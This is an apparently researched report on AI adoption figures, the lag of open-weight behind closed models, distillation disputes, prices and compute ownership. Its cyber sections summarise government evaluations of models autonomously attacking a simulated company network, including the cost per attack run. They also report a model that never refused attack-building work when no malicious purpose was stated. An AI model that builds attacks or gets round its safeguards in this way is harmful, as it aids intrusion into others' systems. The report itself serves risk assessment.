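The highest figure in wide circulation comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Its chapter on the economy states that generative AI reached "close to 53% population-level adoption" within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The sentence names no country or survey. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reported the figure as 53% of the world's population, which can't be right because it would mean about 4.3 billion users. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computer needed to use AI, so practically everyone else on Earth would have to be a user.

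The same Stanford report contradicts that reading. According to Exame, it also gives a rate of 28.3% for the United States and ranks the country 24th, the same figures Microsoft gave for late 2025. The world average cannot be 53% if only two countries, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, are above it. The 53% figure probably describes adults in one country or the answers to one survey, and it should not be treated as a rival estimate to Microsoft's 18.8%.

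The OECD's figure is easier to reconcile with Microsoft's. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, found that 37% of individuals used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft's rate for the North was 24.7% in the second half of that year. The OECD's surveys ask people what they have used, so they can include phone apps, whose use Microsoft has to infer, and services missing from Microsoft's list. People also forget, guess and interpret the question differently. Someone who read an automatic summary above their search results might reasonably answer yes. Microsoft also moves some European rates towards the world average, which lowers its figure.

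| Figure | Population | What counts as use | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8%, from The Korea Times | People aged 15 to 64 worldwide, spring 2026 | Estimated use of a listed AI service in the period | How widespread is current use across the world, and is it rising? |
| 37%, from the OECD | Individuals in its member countries, 2025 | A person reports using generative AI | How common is use in mostly rich countries? |
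| 53%, from Stanford HAI | Not stated beside the figure | Not stated beside the figure | None, until readers know whom it covers |
| 700 million, from Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT's consumer accounts, July 2025 | Activity within a week | How large is one service? |
| 88%, from Exame | Organisations in a survey, 2025 | The organisation uses AI | How many organisations have at least started? |

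More people have *ever* used AI than use it in a given period, because many try a chatbot and don't return, or return only now and then. Microsoft's earlier report put the number who had ever used AI at 1.2 billion in 2025, well above the roughly 870 million people implied by its rate for the second half of the year.

### National income, language and the choice of product

Within the two broad groups, AI use closely follows national income. Misra and colleagues ranked countries by income per head and by AI use and found a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because the estimate of AI use depends on how many people own computers, and that number is higher in richer countries. The relationship also flattens among rich countries. AI use in most of them was between 25% and 45% in 2025, with the United States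 and Denmark below the level their income would predict and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore far above it.

The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the use of Anthropic's Claude models, finds a similar pattern: use per person rises by about 0.7% for each 1% increase in income per head. A country twice as rich as another would therefore have about 62% more use per person, and one ten times as rich would have five times as much. The index also finds that the top 20 countries' share of Claude use grew from 45% to 48%, while Microsoft's ratio between North and South hardly changed.

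These findings don't necessarily conflict. Microsoft estimates how many people use any of several AI services, while Anthropic measures how much people use its own. If existing users in rich countries start giving Claude longer and more frequent tasks, concentration can rise without any change in the number of users. The 0.7% figure comes from comparing countries, so it is not a forecast of what happens when one country grows richer. An index of a single American product also poorly represents places where people prefer something else or where the company doesn't operate.

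DeepSeek published its model's weights and also offered a free chatbot. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, although its records from Russia are thin. People in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. A measure based on Claude would miss all of these users and understate interest in AI in poor countries.

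Microsoft credits DeepSeek's success to both openness and low cost, but its telemetry records visits to DeepSeek's chatbot, not downloads of the weights. It is therefore mainly evidence that a free hosted service attracts people whom American companies don't serve or who can't pay. Evidence on the use of open weights is much more indirect. The number of Spaces, small applications that people host on Hugging Face, rose from 124,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.46 million in September 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*. This indicates that people are building many applications, but it doesn't measure how many people use them.

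Language also makes a difference. South Korea's rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, the largest increase of any leading country. Successive OpenAI models had scored 16, 75 and then 100 on the Korean university entrance exam. Microsoft attributes the rise in use to this improvement, government policy and an April 2025 craze for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. The timing fits the first two explanations better, because most of the growth came after the craze. Use in Japan also accelerated as models improved in Japanese. Neither case was an experiment, and the models were also improving in other ways, so the size of the language effect is unknown.

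### Who uses chatbots within a country, and for what

National averages hide large differences by age. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2024, cited by Misra and colleagues, 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, but only 6% of those aged 65 or over had. Four in five American high-school and university students now use AI for schoolwork, according to Exame. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly half of the messages adults sent to ChatGPT came from users under 26. Microsoft's upper age limit of 64 therefore excludes few users, while its lower limit of 15 probably excludes more.

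Chatterji and colleagues also studied users' first names. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of active users had typically male names, but by the middle of 2025 that majority had disappeared. Differences by education and occupation lasted longer, at least in how people used the service, with educated users in well-paid professions more likely to use it for work. Use grew faster in poorer countries, which agrees with Microsoft's finding that use in the Global South is growing at roughly the same proportional rate as in the North.

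Software sorted a large sample of conversations by topic, so that no person had to read them. Three topics made up nearly 80% of use: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Tutoring, a form of practical guidance, accounted for about a tenth of messages. Programming made up only about 4%, less than programmers' accounts of AI suggest. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70% in a year. Work messages also increased, but more slowly.

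The study covered only consumer accounts, so it left out employees using a company's ChatGPT subscription and businesses running OpenAI's models inside their own software. Its finding that most use is personal therefore applies only to the consumer app and can't show that individuals use language models more than organisations do.

People in poorer countries seem to use chatbots more for learning. VietNamNet, citing Microsoft's figures, reported that in the second quarter of 2026, use for self-study and developing skills was 29.2% higher in the Global South than the world average, and use for homework and academic help was 32.3% higher. These differences are relative, so if either category made up 10% of use worldwide, it would make up about 13% in the Global South. People in the Global North leaned more towards finding information, planning purchases and asking for advice, according to ETN.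 Younger populations could explain part of the difference, because countries with more students will have more homework.

### Did the public come first?

Karpathy's claim that language models reached individuals before companies and governments is partly about when each group got access. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API in 2020, more than two years before it launched ChatGPT, so businesses that employed programmers could use a large language model before most people had heard of one. The public was the first to use language models on a huge scale. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and later reached the 400 million that Karpathy cited.

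Surveys of organisations don't give a clear date for comparison, because they count older systems as AI, such as software that detects fraud or predicts sales, which many companies had long before ChatGPT. The share of organisations using AI was 55% in 2023 and 78% in 2024, according to figures that Misra and colleagues cite, and 88% in 2025, according to Exame. Some governments also adopted AI early. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and was using AI in public services years before chatbots arrived. It now has the highest rate of public use in the world, at 73.3%. Microsoft believes the early start made residents more willing to use AI. If so, government adoption there helped bring about public use, the opposite of the order Karpathy describes, though the country's wealth and small population may matter as much.

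An organisation counts as a user once any part of it uses AI, so the figures of 88% for organisations and under a fifth for people do not show that organisations are far ahead. If 100 companies each had 100 employees, and one employee at each company used AI, all the companies would count as users but only 1% of their staff would.

Measures of how deeply organisations use AI give Karpathy's view more support. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* reports that, in nearly every department, fewer than 10% of organisations were using AI agents. Most organisations had adopted AI somewhere, but few had handed whole processes to it. Education is an even clearer case of individuals moving first, with institutions still responding. Four in five American students use AI for their schoolwork, but only half of middle and high schools have a policy on it and just 6% of teachers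 consider the rules clear, according to Exame.

Software development has moved faster. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the number of uploads rose 78% in a year to 380 million in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft, which owns the site, reported that requests to merge changes that involved AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million the following March. Hobbyists and large companies both use GitHub, so these records don't show which group drove the increase. They do show that work was changing quickly in at least one field even though overall use of agents was low, so any judgement from 2025 about how deeply people use AI may already be out of date.

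The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Karpathy's claim, that the general public took up chatbots faster than most institutions reorganised their work around language models. It doesn't support the idea that individuals had the technology before organisations did, and there is no common measure of how deeply households, companies and ministries use it.

Even a perfect measure of use would not show whether individuals benefited more, as Karpathy also claims. A student who learns algebra from a chatbot and a student who copies out its answers would look the same in Microsoft's records. An office worker may use AI every day because an employer requires it, and a patient who never uses a chatbot may benefit from a drug that researchers discovered with AI. Some economists try to estimate the value of use directly. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that generative AI was worth $172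 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid, or about $650 per adult. This estimate reflects how much users value the tools, which can differ from how much the tools improved their work, health or education.

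## Measurements of how far downloadable models trail the best

Researchers have to test downloadable models to learn how capable they are, because usage records mostly cover hosted chatbots. In 2026, most tests put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed ones, though some put the gap at eight to ten months. This capability lag largely determines how long the preparation window lasts, because a closed developer's safeguards protect much less once people can download a model with the same ability.

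### Working out a lag

Researchers test an open-weight model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. They then find the first closed model that scored at least as well and count the time between the two releases.

The newest estimate, from December 2026, is by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had an equivalent score, on 4 November. The lag that day was 64 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2.

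Raschka calculated the same figure for models going back to 2024. The lag on release day was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. He used one version of one scoring system, the Progress Index, because its publisher often changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* describes the Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the same results.

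The lag on the day an open-weight model is released is shorter than the average lag, because the lag grows until the next release. Suppose that every four months an open-weight model comes out that matches a two-month-old closed one. The lag grows from two months to six before the next release, and averages four. The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so using the earlier date would shorten the lag by up to 11 days.

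These figures measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. Matching today's best closed model may take more or less time.

### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

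In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag for the year so far at four months. This figure depends on a lenient rule, which can count an open-weight model as having caught up even if it is probably worse than the older closed model. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random selections of the test results, and the open-weight model only had to beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

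The stricter figure fits Epoch AI's other numbers better. The gap in May was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

Other trackers show a similar lag but differ on how it has changed over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, reports that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, measures the difference in average benchmark scores. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August, almost nothing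 in February 2025 and 3.3 points in mid-2026. DeepSeek-R1 came out only a month after V3, which shows how much one release can change these numbers.

Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months using the work of METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time. Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about a year. That extrapolation is shaky, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. The best closed models have also kept improving. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, above the earlier trend, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159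 in the spring.

### The UK study of hacking ability

A lag in general ability is a poor guide to any one danger, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first part used 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

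- 18 suited someone technical with little security background.
- 25 called for one to three years in the field.
- 19 called for three to ten years.
- 8 called for more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

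The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack on its own. AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

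The headline range of "4 to 7 months" therefore combines the best open-weight model's results on two kinds of test, and is not a margin of error. DeepSeek's lag on the network was longer. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it seems to have shrunk. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

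The open-weight models were also cheaper at list prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

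An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If all 70 runs stall early, they may still achieve less than a single run that doesn't, so the saving matters most on tasks V4-Pro can already do. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, and actual costs may differ.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one because the model starts with a foothold inside it, no defender responds, and nothing happens if the model sets off an alarm. AISI had only a few such networks and gave their results less weight than those from the short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. The study doesn't support conclusions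 about biology or any other field.

Other estimates for hacking are close to AISI's. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a hacking version of Epoch's index.

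Anthropic's researchers reported a shorter lag for a narrower ability. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks without human help, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model on the grounds that the ability would spread. The finding also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview in other cyber abilities.

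### Two government assessments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) joined AISI in testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the model is clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the best American models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The assessment does not give the lag in months.

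That single success matters more than the average to an attacker who can keep trying. If each run independently had a one-in-ten chance, ten runs would give a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it a way in.

The other test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so they called the results preliminary.

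The benchmark results that Moonshot published for its own model, Kimi K3, were much more flattering. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Developers choose which results to publish, and they probably include few tests on which their models did badly.

CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.2 on its own, over a wider range of subjects. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability, and equal to Opus 4.6, then four months old, in hacking. On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would then solve about 91% of them.

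GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it the practical work of building an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

### Why the estimates disagree

The results for GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, show how much the answer depends on the test.

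| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding, quoted by CAISI | Between Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Intelligence Index, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks, from AISI | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 4 months |
| Overall ability, from CAISI | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 6 months |
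| Simulated network, from AISI | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers could see the questions in advance. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the lag was about four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting the model until its score on them improves. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do more of this and that its estimates therefore underestimate the lag.

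CAISI's software tests also show a wider gap on private questions than on public ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The two tests require different skills, so earlier exposure to the public questions may explain only part of the difference. Some of the "private" benchmarks had also partly leaked to closed developers, which would make the lag on them look longer than it is.

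Hosting can also increase the measured lag. People who run private benchmarks often use another company's copy of a Chinese model instead of the developer's own service, to keep their questions secret. If that company has set the model up badly, the model scores lower. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. GLM-5.2 also scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

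Token limits affect any test that rewards persistence. Lyptus Research found that with two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take 10.5 hours. A low limit might hide the advantage of a model that makes good use of extra tokens. AISI's lower limit doesn't seem to have changed the lag it measured, because GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens for each task in its full set of 96.

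All the measures miss closed models that only their developers can test. Epoch notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or profit. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed ones on general release, which leaves out models such as Mythos Preview. CAISI could test Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. The lag behind what the public can buy is useful to customers choosing between products, but defenders planning for the most dangerous abilities need the lag behind the best model in existence, which is longer and which no outsider can measure exactly.

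The lag also differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of whether AI could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Nearly all these estimates are for the largest open-weight models, which few people have the hardware to run. Models small enough to run on a single graphics card are considerably further behind.

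### Why the lag is short

Followers need much less computing power than leaders did, which Pilz and colleagues describe as the access effect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

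Developers can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and teaches it to carry out tasks well. By that account, Z.ai's models went from matching Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks to building attacks like those of Mythos Preview without a new base model.

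Ideas and people spread too. DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained R1 to reason by rewarding correct answers, and any rival could try the method. Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and released its first GLM model in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* considers that long experience the simplest explanation of how such a small model could rival the leading American ones. (Interconnects is a newsletter by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models.)

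Distillation is the most disputed explanation. A developer with an account can collect a stronger model's answers and train its own model on the good ones, without access to the stronger model's weights. Open-weight models can therefore gain some of the ability of a closed model that is on public sale, even if its owner never publishes anything. The owner can make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning and closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests.

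### How much distillation explains

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American firms using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

Lambert rejects a broader claim, which he attributes to some observers of the dispute, that Chinese companies produce good models only by stealing American work. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed at most fairly little to Kimi K3 and that Chinese companies are very good at building models. His evidence includes Kimi K3's first place in a public ranking of models that design web pages, and its second and third places overall in two broader rankings. This is reasonable evidence that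 distillation isn't the whole explanation, because a model trained mainly to imitate others would be unlikely to overtake them. It is weaker evidence against distillation as a shortcut, because a developer could copy a rival's answers early in training and improve on them later.

If developers caught up mainly by copying other models, an ability that a company keeps from the public should spread slowly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, yet Z.ai had a model with similar attack-building skills within five months. This is evidence that Chinese developers can match a particular model without copying it. But GPT-5.5, another strong hacking model, was on public sale for most of that time, so the case doesn't rule out distillation. Only the companies' training records could settle how much distillation contributed, and the companies have not published them.

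Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so closed developers instead complain that distillation breaks their terms of service, according to @IT. That gives them grounds to close an account but little power over a foreign company that already has the model's answers.

### What could lengthen the lag

Closed developers may gain an advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these developers could train their models continuously on user feedback. A company that publishes weights sees little of how people use the downloaded copies, and a rival would find it hard to reproduce a closed developer's feedback by distillation.

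The American companies also have an advantage in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Efficient training has largely made up for this so far, but it may not if the next advances depend on much larger training runs.

The lag would grow fastest if the companies that make the best open-weight models stopped publishing them. According to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, developers were waiting longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and they were increasingly doing so for commercial reasons rather than to check safety. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1 and has since built a closed model, Muse Spark. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2.

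Giving away an expensive model is hard to sustain without another source of income. Alibaba and Google can use open models to attract customers to their cloud services, and Nvidia can use them to sell chips, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such business. Chinese state support, including a fund of about $8 billion, partly makes up for this. How soon the public can download models comparable to the best closed ones therefore depends partly on whether the Chinese government still sees an advantage in giving them away.

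## Data on prices and computing power

The cost of AI depends on whether someone uses a model hosted on a company's computers, runs a downloaded model or trains a new one. A question to a hosted model costs cents. Running a downloaded model takes anything from one graphics card to more than $100,000 of hardware. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online for anyone to download in the summer of 2026, but few people own a machine that could run it. The companies that train the best models spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

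### Using a hosted model

A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of the same length costs 4.8 cents at Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, which is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The price can be this low because many people share the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. About half of its compute that year went to serving customers. With around a billion users, that is the equivalent of roughly one H100 for every thousand people.

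Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell more slowly within each class of model. They halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models (a fall of 47% a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models (36% a year).

The price of a given result has fallen faster than this, because a cheap new model can often do what an expensive old one did. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Its data ended in March 2025, and it warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

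The lower estimate is the better guide to a customer's bill. Epoch compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole test. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens, the answer costs half as much as before.

### Running a downloaded model

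Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. If each parameter takes up four bits, or half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes. Storing it would take 44 of Nvidia's RTX 5090s, top gaming cards that hold 32 gigabytes each. In August 2025 Epoch AI put the price of one card at just under $2,500, so the set would cost nearly $110,000. That price excludes the computers that house the cards, and the set would have almost no memory left for the text the model is working on. The cards would also have to exchange results constantly, which they do slowly. Data-centre chips exchange data much faster, but the 18 H100s needed to store the same model would have cost about $450,000 in early 2025.

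For $110,000, a person could instead buy 2.3 million of those 4.8-cent answers from Fable 5.2, a better model. At 100 questions a day, they would last 63 years. Saving money is therefore a poor reason for an individual to run a model of this size, though some people might pay for privacy or to avoid a developer's safeguards.

Companies with thousands of heavy users can save a lot by switching to open-weight models. The online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The German software company SAP has also replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. Both companies found the cheaper models good enough for some jobs, though they may not work as well as the models they replaced. Kimi K3's licence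 suits such customers because a company that uses the model only internally doesn't need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while some businesses that sell access to it do.

A single 32-gigabyte card can hold at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each, about 2% of the number in Kimi K3. Even so, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba released that July, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 the previous December. By then, however, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had scored 68. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

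Epoch's newer estimate of a four-month lag doesn't update this finding, because the leading open-weight models it covers are far too large to run on a single graphics card.

The single-card lag matters for misuse, because hosting companies can no longer monitor or block people who run an equally capable model at home.

### Training a new model

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

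These sums are much larger than the price of training one model because they also cover serving customers and unsuccessful research. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and only a minority for final training runs. A developer that already knows which methods work can skip many of those experiments, which helps explain how followers such as Moonshot manage on smaller budgets.

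A university department with $1 million could have bought 40 H100s at the early 2025 price of $25,000 each. OpenAI had access to about 44,000 times as much computing power. Forty H100s are enough to adapt an existing open-weight model or train a small one, so open weights let academics study models they could not have built.

### Who owns the computing power

In November 2025 Microsoft reported that the United States and China together had 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. The figure is based on International Energy Agency estimates of 53.7 gigawatts for the United States and 31.9 for China, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). These figures imply a world total of about 100 gigawatts, with 54% in the United States and 32% in China.

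Other estimates are lower. S&P Global estimates that the two countries have 39% and 22% of the data-centre power available to computing equipment, or 61% together. Brookings, an American think tank, puts the US share of data centres' electricity use at 45% in 2024. Some power goes on cooling and some capacity stands idle, so capacity, available power and electricity use differ, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 61% and 86%. It is safer to say that the two countries have well over half.

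All these figures also include data centres that store files and run websites. The world's leading AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Cooling and other equipment can roughly double that, but the total would be only about a fifth of the 100 gigawatts.

The American lead is much larger when only AI hardware is counted. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, estimated in May 2025 that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

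| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, calculated from Microsoft's figures | 54% | 32% |
| Power available to computing equipment, from S&P Global | 39% | 22% |
| Data centres' electricity use in 2024, from Brookings | 45% | – |
| Location of advanced AI clusters, May 2025, from the Carnegie Endowment | Almost 75% | – |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025, from Epoch AI | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

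The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world total.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would add about a tenth to a Chinese total of roughly a million H100-equivalents. Smuggling continued in 2025, but even several times as many chips would leave China far behind. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

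The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta also use their own chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts. Epoch's central estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30% of the world total. Anyone with enough money can rent some of the rest, but a company that rents its chips depends on a few owners, several of which compete with it.

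### Public programmes and poorer countries

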